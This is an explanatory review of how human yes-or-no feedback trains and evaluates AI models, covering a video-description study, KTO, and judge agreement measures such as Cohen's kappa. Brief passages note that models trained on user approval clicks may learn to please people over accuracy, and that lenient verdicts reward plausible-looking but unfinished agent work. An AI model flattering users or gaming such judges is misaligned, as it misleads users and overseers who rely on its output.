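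With only five judges, the formula also overstates human agreement because it compares each judge with themselves. For a four-to-one split it gives 68%, but only six of the ten pairs of different judges agree, which is 60%. If Zhang and colleagues applied the formula directly to the observed splits, as their description suggests, correcting for this lowers the human score from 82.6% to about 78%. Their best network scored 81.4%, so by this measure a 2018 model may already have passed the typical person on distortions that resembled its training data. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) also warns that five judgements per item leave a lot of uncertainty about what people in general would choose. Its own model reached 68.8% agreement on this dataset.

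People can be so inconsistent that comparing a machine's judgments with theirs shows almost nothing. In *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026), 115 people looked at two pairs of words or images and chose the pair that was more similar in meaning. Sniff AI's embedding model did best of the 12 models, matching people on about 69% of the word comparisons. Five models that handle both images and text matched people on only 52% to 56% of comparisons between an image and a word, where guessing would give 50%.

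That result may reflect disagreement among people rather than a failure of the models. When exactly two people judged a comparison, they agreed 52.8% of the time. Nearly all of these must have been image–word comparisons, since the other kinds had nine or ten judgements each on average. The researchers paired the words at random, so many questions probably had no sensible answer. Li and colleagues see the disagreement as real diversity in how people understand similarity, but acknowledge that they can't separate it from individual noise.

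### Newer models that can see

More recent models can judge images directly. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had several of them rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. The researchers used these ratings to build a map in which similar rocks lie close together, then rotated and stretched it to fit a map based on people's judgements. For GPT-4o, positions on the two maps correlated at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for whether a rock was reddish or greenish.

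The researchers also used each map to predict how other people would sort 120 rocks into ten categories. GPT-4o's map explained 89.5% of the variation in their answers, compared with 83.5% for the map made from human ratings. Llama 4 also beat the human map, while Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 did worse. Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ratings are a less noisy version of human perception. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human map imprecise, and more ratings might have made it as predictive as GPT-4o's. Adding five more rock features to the prediction reduced the difference between the two maps to less than one percentage point.

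A model's apparent similarity to people can also depend on the scoring method. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared image critiques written by nine models, including GPT-5.5, with critiques written by people. On two automatic measures of text similarity, all nine models matched people more closely than people matched one another, but none did on two other measures. The paper treats the apparent success as an artifact because much of the score depends on the length of the critique. People who compared the model and human critiques directly rated their similarity between "mostly different" and "half similar".

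Disagreement between people matters less when the question has a correct answer, such as whether two images differ at all. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) made a change larger step by step until a person or model noticed it. People noticed distortions at a level 26% lower than the best model did, changes in viewpoint at 41% lower, and added content at 89% lower. The best model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, so the gap may have narrowed.

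## How much can a yes-or-no answer teach a vision model?

In the scent and fabric games, people's feedback changed the system's next guess but not the model. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) trained models on the feedback they collected. They compared yes-or-no answers with three more detailed kinds of feedback, and measured the effort each kind took and the accuracy of the trained models.

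### Four ways to check a sentence

Participants watched short clips of everyday activities, each paired with a sentence such as "Person carries bags of books up the stairs", and checked whether the sentence was right. One group only answered yes or no. A second group marked the wrong words, and a third replaced them, for example changing "bags of books" to "paper towels". The last group could rewrite the sentence or add details in free text.

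The study ran online, and 149 people took part for extra credit. Shahriari and colleagues dropped 13 whose average quality score was below 60%, leaving 136 in groups of 31 to 35. Everyone had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips, so finishing them all allowed an average of 18 seconds per clip. Half of the descriptions were correct, 25% had one error, 15% had two and 10% were completely wrong. The researchers adapted the descriptions from a video dataset called STAR and set the mix of errors themselves, although the paper calls the descriptions AI-generated. A real model's mistakes may be harder to spot than these.

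To score the feedback, the researchers split each sentence into n parts. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four: the person, the action, the object and the place. The quality score is

Q = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

where δᵢ is 1 if the participant handled part i correctly, by keeping it when it was right or by fixing or removing it when it was wrong, and 0 otherwise. A yes-or-no answer has no parts, so it scores either 1 or 0. Free text and corrections can score above 1 if the person adds accurate details.

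This scoring favours the detailed methods. If one part out of four is wrong and the participant misses it, a yes-or-no answer scores 0, while someone marking words gets 0.75 for correctly leaving the other three parts unmarked. The 60% cut-off was uneven across methods for the same reason. If every sentence had four parts and the researchers applied the cut-off to all 100 clips, as their flow chart suggests, someone who never marked a word would score about 76% and stay in the study. Someone who always clicked "yes" would score 50% and be removed. Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge that the scale differs between methods and put more weight on how each group changed over time.

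Their main analysis also left out the correct descriptions, so the yes-or-no group's score is the share of wrong descriptions that people caught. It doesn't measure how often they rejected a correct one. When the researchers included the correct descriptions, they found the same overall trends.

### What the extra detail cost

The yes-or-no group was the fastest, followed by the group that marked words. Correcting words and writing free text took longest, with no significant difference between the two. The published times are in seconds per part of the sentence, adjusted for the length of the clip, so they are hard to convert into a cost per clip.

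Free text had the highest average quality score. The other three methods did not differ significantly from one another, even though the scoring gave partial credit for marking and correcting words but not for yes-or-no answers. People who marked or corrected words spent more time than those who answered yes or no, but their scores were not clearly better.

The researchers also divided the 100 clips into four blocks of 25. All groups got faster, mostly between the first block and the second. Quality stayed steady for three blocks and then dropped in the last, most sharply for the free-text group, which had scored highest until then but fell below both the marking and correcting groups. The free-text group also became faster than the people correcting words, so they seem to have been writing less carefully.

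Shahriari and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue and boredom, as does University of Florida's *Keeping humans in the loop*, a news summary of the study. That is plausible, but the researchers recorded only response times and feedback, not how tired people felt. The time limit could also have caused the decline, because people using the slowest methods would have had to rush to finish. Some people probably ran out of time. With 136 people and four blocks, there should be 544 block averages, but the published test statistics imply that about 30 are missing.

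Either explanation is a reason to keep free-text sessions short. Shahriari and colleagues suggest using free text early and structured corrections for longer work. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a more expensive solution. A model drafts a detailed video caption, a person writes a critique, and the model revises the caption. Annotators complete a month of paid training, then earn bonuses when reviewers find no errors in their work. Reviewers earn bonuses for valid corrections.

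### Training two models on the feedback

In the second experiment, Shahriari and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language models, Video-LLaVA (from 2023) and the slightly newer LLaVA-NeXT-Video, as judges of whether a description matched its clip. They used 80 of the 100 clips for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing.

The researchers also tried to get the benefits of free text without asking people to write it. They had the language model Llama 3 turn the other kinds of feedback into complete sentences, then trained the models again on those sentences.

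| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | After rewriting | Video-LLaVA | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes or no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Wrong words corrected | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Rewriting helped only when people had supplied the right words. If a participant changes "bags of books" to "paper towels", Llama 3 can write "Person carries paper towels up the stairs". If the participant only answers "no", Llama 3 has to guess which part is wrong and what should replace it, and it may well change "stairs" and keep "bags of books". Shahriari and colleagues found that the sentences it produced from such answers were plausible but often incorrect. Yes-or-no feedback lost 2.1 points with LLaVA-NeXT-Video and 38.9 with Video-LLaVA.

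False details alone don't easily explain a score of 26%, since guessing would give about 50%. The wording of the question may have contributed. The prompt gave the original description, then the feedback, and asked whether "the above information" described the video. When the feedback was itself a description, the model could have judged it instead of the original and answered "yes" where the reference label was "no".

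### Was the answer in the prompt?

The larger problem is that the prompt contained the person's feedback at all. When a participant had rejected a description, the prompt included a statement that the user had answered "NO", followed by essentially the same question.

The test prompts probably included this feedback, although Shahriari and colleagues do not say so outright. They define each instance of the task as a video, a description and human feedback. They give one standard prompt, with a slot for the feedback, and mention no other version for testing. Their example prompts show the feedback together with the correct answer and a mark for whether the model got it right.

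If the model saw the feedback at test time, it could do well without watching the video. In the yes-or-no condition, it could copy the user's answer and be right as often as the users were. With corrections or free text, it could compare two sentences and answer "no" if they disagreed. The accuracies in the table would then measure how easily a model can read the answer from each kind of feedback, not whether training had corrected what the model perceived.

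The results from the two comparison models are inconclusive. Without feedback, both models scored exactly 40%, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if that answer was right for four of the ten test clips. A further version, trained only on correct descriptions, reached 100%, which the researchers take as proof that the models can do the task. But its training included no mismatches, so it did little to teach the model to answer "no". If the test descriptions for that version were also all correct, it could have scored 100% by always answering "yes".

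Ten test clips are also too few to rank the methods. The models must have answered several times per clip, perhaps with feedback from different participants, because the text gives unrounded accuracies such as 83.6%, which ten single answers can't produce. But extra answers about the same clips don't make up for having so few clips. If each clip counted once, eight right out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the difference between 80% for yes-or-no answers and 90% for free text could easily be chance.

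A few extra tests would have helped. The researchers could have removed the feedback from the test prompts, reversed it to see whether the models followed it, or taken away the video.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, ran the test without video on other models. They trained the models on multiple-choice questions about actions, such as whether someone moves an object left or right, after removing every question that the untrained model could reliably answer from the text alone. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on new clips from the same dataset and on a different benchmark, Perception Test.

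| Test | Training | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Before | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Same dataset | After | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | Before | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Perception Test | After | 61.1% | 38.3% |

On the same dataset, the model learned both to use the video better and to guess from the wording. On the other benchmark, its accuracy with video didn't change, but it got much better at answering without video. All seven models that Shin and colleagues trained gained at least 20 points in text-only accuracy on the original dataset. These models picked up subtle patterns in the wording of the answer options, whereas the feedback prompts contained the user's verdict in plain words.

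Shin and colleagues reduced the problem by recording which directions in the model's internal activations carried text-only input, then removing the part of each training update that acted on those directions. Accuracy with video rose nearly as much as before, while text-only accuracy rose much less.

### How much information a "no" carries

Information theory gives an upper limit on what one answer can teach. If a "yes" has probability p, the answer carries on average

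H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely, as in the video study, but only 0.47 bits when 90% of the descriptions are correct. A correction can carry much more. Suppose a sentence has one wrong part out of four, and each part has 19 equally likely alternatives. "No" provides 1 bit, marking the wrong part adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and supplying the right words adds log₂ 19, or about 4.2. The correction carries about seven times as much information as the "no".

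A full label also takes longer to give. In *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2020), three people took 2.72 seconds per image to judge whether a model had labeled photographs correctly. Choosing the right label from 1,000 categories takes about a minute, according to an earlier study. The full label carries about 10 bits, so yes-or-no answers can provide about twice as much information per second if they are all correct and the model is right half the time, as it was in this test. If 7.7% of the answers are wrong, in line with the 92.3% precision these people achieved, each carries only about 0.6 bits.

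A model that is usually wrong learns very little from yes-or-no answers. If it guesses at random among 100 categories, a "yes" reveals the right one, but 99% of the answers will be "no", and each "no" rules out only one category. On average, each answer provides 0.08 bits of information. Hu and colleagues therefore began with some full labels so that the model could make reasonable guesses, then asked people to check them.

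Hu and colleagues compared 10,000 full labels with a mixture of 3,000 full labels and 47,000 yes-or-no answers, which by their count contained about the same number of bits. When the model learned only from the "yes" answers, the mixture did slightly worse than the full labels. The "yes" answers added about 25,000 correct labels, but mostly for easy images the model already recognized. They then used the "no" answers too, by forcing the model's probability for each rejected category to nearly zero. Accuracy rose by 4.37 points, and the mixture finished 4 points ahead of the full labels.

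Yes-or-no answers can also teach a model where objects are in an image. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016) trained object detectors without anyone drawing boxes around the objects. The computer proposed a box, and a person said whether it was close enough. After a "no", the computer ruled out every candidate box that overlapped heavily with the rejected one and proposed another.

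After 5.8 hours of checking, the detector scored 45% on mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, compared with 27% without any checking. Training on hand-drawn boxes gave 51%, but drawing them would have taken between 33 and 53 hours. With only 5.8 hours of drawing, the detector would have scored 30% to 33%. The checkers were wrong in 14.8% of their "yes" answers and 8.5% of their "no" answers, but most of these mistakes were in borderline cases and did little harm to training. This is much better evidence that yes-or-no answers can improve a model's vision than the video study provides, because the detector was tested on new images without any human feedback.

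Papadopoulos and colleagues also asked people to name the type of error, such as a box around only part of the object. Each answer took 2.4 seconds instead of 1.6. The computer needed fewer checks, but reaching the same 45% took 7.7 hours, so the extra detail wasn't worth the time.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) had annotators highlight the region of each image that mattered for its label. Models trained with these highlights needed between a tenth and a third as many images to reach the same accuracy. The paper estimates that highlighting costs 3.6 cents per image, three times as much as a label. If the label is an additional cost, each highlighted image costs four times as much as one with only a label, so highlighting saves money only when it cuts the number of images to less than a quarter.

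### From a verdict to a change in the model

The image classifier and the object detector could use a "no" to rule out options from a list, but a model that writes descriptions has no such list because it could write countless other sentences.

The simplest solution is to train only on approved outputs, as Liang and colleagues did with successful robot sessions. This discards everything people rejected.

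Another option is to use the verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, with R = 1 for "yes" and R = 0 for "no". In a basic version, the model writes several descriptions y of the same video x, and training changes the probability π(y|x) of each one in proportion to

(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

Here b is the average reward, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change to the model's internal numbers that would make y more likely. If people approve two out of eight descriptions, b is 0.25, so each approved description gets a weight of +0.75 and each rejected one gets −0.25. If people approve all eight or reject all eight, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

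The whole description shares one reward, so "up the stairs" gets the same negative weight as "bags of books". It takes many examples to show which words caused the rejections. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a popular training library, estimates that this kind of training extracts roughly one bit per attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the training can still work because that bit is about success at the task. Ordinary language-model training provides far more bits, but most of them help to predict the next word, which matters only indirectly to the task.

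### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Before 2024, the leading ways of training language models on human feedback relied on comparisons between two responses to the same input. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only single responses marked good or bad. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Training minimizes

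L = E[λ_y − v(x, y)]

where E is the average over all the rated examples, x is an input and y is the response. The value v depends on the verdict:

v(x, y) = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if y is good

v(x, y) = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if y is bad

The log ratio r = log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) compares the response's probability under π_θ, the model in training, with its probability under π_ref, a fixed copy from before training. It starts at zero and becomes positive if the response grows more likely, or negative if it grows less likely. The function σ is the same 0-to-1 curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β controls how quickly it levels off. λ_D and λ_U weight good and bad examples respectively, and λ_y is whichever of the two applies.

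The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has moved from the copy overall. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is the average of r over responses y′ that the model would write. Making a good response more likely therefore counts for little if the model has moved just as far overall. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so the method pairs each input with the response to another input in the same batch, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative.

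For example, if both weights are 1, β is 0.1 and z₀ is 0, each rated response starts with a loss of 0.5. If the model doubles the probability of a good response, r is 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.483. Halving the probability of a bad response lowers the loss by the same amount.

The weights are useful because users rarely give equal numbers of good and bad ratings. When there is one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good example 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. In one test they discarded 90% of the good examples, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the remaining data still did better than one trained on the full set of comparisons with DPO, a leading comparison method.

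They also trained a Mistral model on only one response per input, so it had 72% less data and no pairs to compare. Its responses beat the dataset's own answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a model trained with DPO on all the pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the two methods roughly tied.

These experiments used text, and their "good" and "bad" labels came from comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues labeled the preferred response good and the other one bad, although both might have been good, or both bad. They describe this as naive. With this method, if the model assigns a good response an extremely low probability, that difficult example has almost no effect on training. This protects against wrong labels, but it may also prevent the model from learning from the correct labels it most needs.

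### Unpaired labels since 2025

Later work has focused on the reference point and on getting more from a few labels. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) finds that estimating the reference point from the examples in a batch introduces bias, and proposes a correction that makes training more stable. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses a small set of comparisons to teach the model to score responses, then applies a threshold to the scores to label a much larger set of unrated responses as good or bad. This saves human effort, but any mistake in the threshold affects all of the new labels. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to language models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word.

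KTO is less useful for a model that only has to answer yes or no, like the two in the video study. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for such a model KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for learning from yes-or-no labels. It differs from standard logistic regression mainly in that it can weight the two labels unequally and reduces the influence of examples the model is already confident about.

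Companies can also collect these labels from ordinary users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's AI assistant would click a "Love" button. They chose that button partly because it was the reaction most strongly correlated with users coming back. A 10-point increase in a new user's share of thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, while the same increase in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. These correlations show that the clicks help indicate whether people like the assistant, but a model trained on them may learn to please people at the expense of accuracy.

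## How reliable are human yes-or-no judgements?

The training methods described so far accept each "good" or "bad" rating without checking it. Whether this is safe depends on how often a second person would give the same rating and how often the rating is right. People can agree and still be wrong, so researchers need to measure agreement and correctness separately.

### Measuring agreement

In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent attempt 100 computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. Human reviewers marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A model judge, which could open files and settings on the computer, marked the same attempts.

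| | Model judge: success | Model judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: success | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Human: failure | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Here it is (23 + 71) / 100, or 94%. But some agreement would happen by chance. The reviewers called 29% of the attempts successes, and the model judge called 23% successes. If both had handed out those labels at random, they would have agreed on a success 6.7% of the time (0.29 × 0.23) and on a failure 54.7% of the time (0.71 × 0.77), or about 61.3% altogether. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

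κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o stands for the percent agreement, and p_e for how often the judges would have agreed if they had labeled at random. For these 100 tasks, κ = (0.94 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.84, so the judges' agreement was 84% of the way from chance to perfect. Researchers conventionally call values above 0.8 "almost perfect", although the cut-off is arbitrary.

Kappa measures agreement between the two judges without treating either as correct. To score one against the other, researchers have to choose whose verdicts serve as the reference labels. If they choose the human verdicts, a false positive is a failure that the model judge labels a success, and a false negative is a success that it labels a failure. The model judge made no false positives and six false negatives. Several measures use these counts but divide by different totals.

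| Measure | Meaning | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of failures that the judge passes | 0 of 71, 0% |
| False negative rate | Share of successes that the judge fails | 6 of 29, 21% |
| Precision | Share of the judge's passes that are successes | 23 of 23, 100% |
| Recall | Share of successes that the judge passes | 23 of 29, 79% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of failures identified | 90% |

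A judge that called every attempt a failure would agree with the reviewers 71% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 50%.

If Shi and colleagues had used the model's verdicts as the reference, the six disputed attempts would have counted as false positives by the human reviewers. The counts don't show who was right. Five of the six involved office documents, where a reviewer can easily overlook a detail. But in a separate test, the model judge's mistakes came mostly from misreading the task requirements, for instance by taking them too literally, so the reviewers may well have been right.

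### When almost every answer is the same

Suppose two judges rate 100 attempts, each passes 50, and they agree on 90 (45 passes and 45 fails). Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.80. If each judge instead passes 90 and they still agree on 90 (85 passes and 5 fails), chance agreement rises to 82% (0.81 + 0.01) and kappa drops to 0.44.

If both judges give every item the same single label, chance agreement is 100% and the kappa formula divides zero by zero. This happened with 15 of the tasks above, which used the Chrome browser. The reviewers and the model judge called all of them failures, so they agreed completely and kappa was undefined. If only one judge uses a single label, kappa is exactly 0, however often the two agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which had two annotators check each stage of an AI pipeline, reports a kappa of 0.000 in some subsets for this reason.

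Researchers call this the kappa paradox, which *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) credits to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which three experts marked nearly all of an AI pipeline's annotations correct. Their verdicts matched 92.6% of the time, yet kappa was 0.067.

A common response is to report a prevalence-adjusted kappa, known as PABAK. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses it instead of Cohen's kappa for people checking translations, nearly all of which were acceptable. With k categories,

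PABAK = (k p_o − 1) / (k − 1)

For yes-or-no verdicts this is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the proportion of items on which the judges agree, so 92.6% agreement gives 0.85. That is much higher than 0.067, but it is only percent agreement on a different scale, so it can't show whether the judges agree about the rare items.

The low kappa reflects how rarely the experts agreed on which items were incorrect. If the three experts rejected items about equally often, their figures imply that when one called an item incorrect, another agreed only about one time in ten. This hardly matters if the aim is to confirm that most annotations are fine, but it matters a great deal if people are supposed to find the bad ones. Publishing the four counts, as Shi and colleagues did, lets readers see both the overall agreement and the agreement on incorrect items.

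### How often do people agree?

For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Browserbase had outside annotators judge an agent's attempts at tasks on websites. On the 103 tasks with exactly two annotators, the pair agreed 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.57) about whether the agent had achieved the user's goal. They agreed less often, 72.8% of the time (kappa 0.45), about whether it had worked well given the obstacles it met.

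People can agree far more closely than this. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split long computer tasks into an average of nine subgoals. For each step of an agent's attempt, an annotator and a more experienced reviewer separately recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at (kappa = 0.987), whether that subgoal was feasible (0.847), whether the step made progress (0.869) and whether it completed the subgoal (0.940).

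A subgoal leaves less to interpret than a whole task, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The annotators also had at least six months' experience with this kind of work, passed tests before they started, and spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task, while the Browserbase annotators practised on ten examples with known answers. Since the tasks, agents and people all differed, the two studies can't show how much each factor contributed.

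Annotators may also answer differently when asked the same question again. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated some questions in the annotators' work. Their two answers matched exactly 82% of the time, on a scale that included half marks. On a yes-or-no scale, 82% self-agreement would mean one answer in ten was a slip, if people had a settled view of each item and departed from it at random. Clearer instructions about the goal would not remove these slips, though a second look might.

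### Agreed and wrong

AgentRewardBench is a public collection of 1,302 attempts by web agents, which experts labeled as successes or failures. The annotators agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues randomly selected 30 high-quality attempts that the annotators had labeled as successes and in which the agent had stopped within its step limit. An expert re-examined these 30 and rejected eight.

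The expert found that 8 of the 30 passes in the audit (27%) were wrong, so the precision of the human labels in this sample was 73%. Rosset and colleagues call the 27% a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of real failures that judges pass. The audit can't measure that share because the expert didn't check any attempts that the annotators had failed.

The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The annotators had marked 312 attempts in which the agent stopped in time as passes. If 27% of those passes were wrong, about 83 attempts should have been failures. The annotators had also marked 946 attempts as failures. If every other label was right, the false positive rate would be 83 / (83 + 946), or about 8%. Both the 27% and the 8% are rough, since a sample of 30 is compatible with about 12% to 46% of passes being wrong.

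The expert's verdicts are a second opinion under stricter guidelines, and the published example of a wrongly passed task depends partly on how the task's wording is read. The agent had to find the item on a page "whose image is a desktop screenshot", and it chose a spring mattress whose picture was a screenshot from a phone. The annotators accepted this choice, and the expert rejected it. The expert was probably right, but another person could agree with the expert's reading of some tasks and not others.

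The Browserbase annotators provide more evidence that people judge tasks successful too often. After giving their own verdicts, they saw the verdict and reasoning of an AI verifier built by Microsoft, and could change their minds. They changed 34 of their verdicts on the outcome, about one in six, 31 of them from success to failure.

One annotator described several of these cases. One agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Another, looking for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, set all the right filters but picked a car when the results showed a cheaper one. The annotator had also assumed that some parcel shops offered the usual services, although no screenshot showed this. The experience made the annotator wary of "rewarding plausibility over verified completion", a weakness that a system trained on such verdicts could learn to exploit.

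Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, since only one of the 34 changes went against its verdict. Anyone can check the Porsche and map errors, so deference can't explain every change. But the experiment didn't include deliberately wrong explanations, so it couldn't measure how much annotators deferred.

After these changes, agreement between annotators rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, which Rosset and colleagues describe as a slight improvement, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The published figures imply that the share of attempts marked as successes fell from about 39% to 25%. Because failures were more common, chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%, more than actual agreement did, which lowered kappa. The main change was that annotators became stricter, which neither measure would show on its own.

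### When people correct the test

Automatic tests can mark successful attempts as failures, the opposite error to that of lenient human judges. OSWorld-Verified is a widely used set of computer tasks, each with a script that checks the computer's final state. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the scripts by hand on 361 tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first reviewed every attempt that the scripts had passed and found no false positives. Two researchers then reviewed the attempts that the scripts had failed. One flagged 37 as real successes and the other 35, with 34 in common.

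Cui and colleagues report the overlap between the two researchers as a Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of tasks both flagged divided by the number at least one flagged. It was 34 / 38, or 89.5%. The coefficient leaves out the tasks that both left as failures. The scripts had passed 55.9% of the tasks and failed about 159, and the researchers agreed on 97% of the failed tasks, with a kappa of about 0.93.

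The script's verdict stood unless both researchers agreed on a correction. The 34 corrections they agreed on raise the model's success rate from 55.9% to about 65%, so the scripts had missed about one in seven successes.

Some scripts accepted only one way of doing a task. When asked to change Chrome's language to Korean, the agent did it with typed commands instead of the browser's menus, and the script marked the task as failed. In another task, the agent had to recognise a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". A person can see that this means the same as "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg", which were on the script's short list of accepted names, but the script rejected it.

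The third kind of case is less clear. The task was to add a column to a table that already used columns A and B. The agent put the new column in D, while the script checked only C. Both researchers worked in the field and reviewed only attempts that a script had failed, so they were looking for mistakes by the scripts. They may have been more generous about such cases than someone judging the attempts without knowing the script's result.

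### Why judges disagree

The column in D is an example of an ambiguous goal. Rosset and colleagues give another: if a user asks where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place, can the answer leave out its secondary venue in Mexico City? Two careful people who know all the facts can still disagree, because the verdict depends on what the user would accept. Asking the user would help, as would a written rule agreed in advance. Under the Microsoft guidelines, judges decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, focusing on the main intention. For example, a table booking normally still counts if the agent makes it through a different website from the one the user requested.

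Judges may also agree on the goal but apply different standards. One might pass an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, while another fails it. Wang and colleagues describe a programming step that adds a requested function but also introduces a bug. A judge can focus on the function and call the step progress, or focus on the bug and decide it isn't. Wang and colleagues suspect that such subjectivity explains why agreement was lower for progress than for completion.

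In other disagreements, there is a right answer and one judge missed it, as with the cheaper Porsche. Similarly, a judge may call a subgoal impossible because the menu option it requires is in a submenu they haven't seen. Long recordings and fatigue make such oversights more likely. Fatigue may have lowered quality in the video-description study.

These causes need different remedies. Another rater can catch an oversight, but if the instructions are ambiguous, adding raters mainly shows how their opinions differ.

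### Several judges

The usual remedy is a majority vote. If three judges are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94

But a vote, like an average, can't remove a mistake that the judges share. Suppose every judge misses a flaw on 10% of tasks, and each is right 94.4% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 85% of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right only 89% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 90%.

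A majority vote can also overrule the one judge who is right. If each judge has only a 30% chance of spotting a subtle failure, a majority of three will catch it only 22% of the time. A stricter rule, which passes an attempt only if all three judges pass it, would catch the failure 66% of the time. But if each judge also wrongly fails 5% of real successes, the stricter rule would fail 14% of them. The stricter rule makes sense when a false positive does much more harm than a false negative, for example when developers plan to train on the approved attempts.

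When two judges disagreed, Rosset and colleagues brought in a third person and took the majority view, whereas Cui and colleagues used the script's verdict. This was reasonable because they had found the script's passes reliable, but it meant that a response the script had marked as a failure stayed a failure if only one researcher judged it a success.

Equal votes waste information when some judges are better than others. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each judge's accuracy and the correct labels together, without needing any known answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, each judge j has two unknown rates: a_j, the probability of passing a real success, and b_j, the probability of failing a real failure. If π is the overall share of successes, the odds that an attempt succeeded are

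π / (1 − π) × a_j / (1 − b_j) for each judge who passed it × (1 − a_j) / b_j for each judge who failed it

The method starts with majority votes as provisional labels and uses them to estimate every judge's rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the odds for each attempt, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

For example, suppose half of all attempts succeed and three judges each pass 90% of real successes. Anna catches 90% of failures, but Ben and Carl catch only 40%. Ben and Carl pass an attempt, and Anna fails it. Each pass multiplies the odds of success by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and Anna's verdict multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. Together, the three verdicts lower the odds from 1 to 0.25, a 20% chance that the attempt succeeded, although it would count as a success under a majority vote.

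The method assumes that judges make mistakes independently of one another among items with the same true answer. If Ben and Carl share a misreading, the calculation may overestimate their accuracy and underestimate Anna's. The method also needs at least three judges, because two judges' joint verdicts give only three independent proportions, too few to determine five unknowns (two rates for each judge, plus π). Most of the studies above used two judges per item, but they could still estimate accuracy by including some items with known answers. Those items would also help to expose a misreading that all the judges share.

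### What discussion hides

Judges who disagree can discuss the case and settle on one label. This works well when one judge missed something, because another can point it out. It works less well when judges apply different standards, because the more senior or more confident judge may prevail. The final labels don't show whether the discussion corrected an oversight or one judge deferred to another.

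Labels that annotators settle by discussion don't show where they first disagreed. If the Browserbase annotators had discussed their 21 disagreements and published only the final labels, readers would have seen 103 labels that looked equally certain. A developer who then tested a model judge on those labels would count it as wrong whenever it agreed with the annotator who gave way, even if that annotator was experienced.

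*Move Fast and Mend Things* avoids some of this problem by reporting how well its two annotators agreed before they settled their differences. It uses the settled labels as the reference. *RupeeBias* also calculates agreement from the first, independent ratings.

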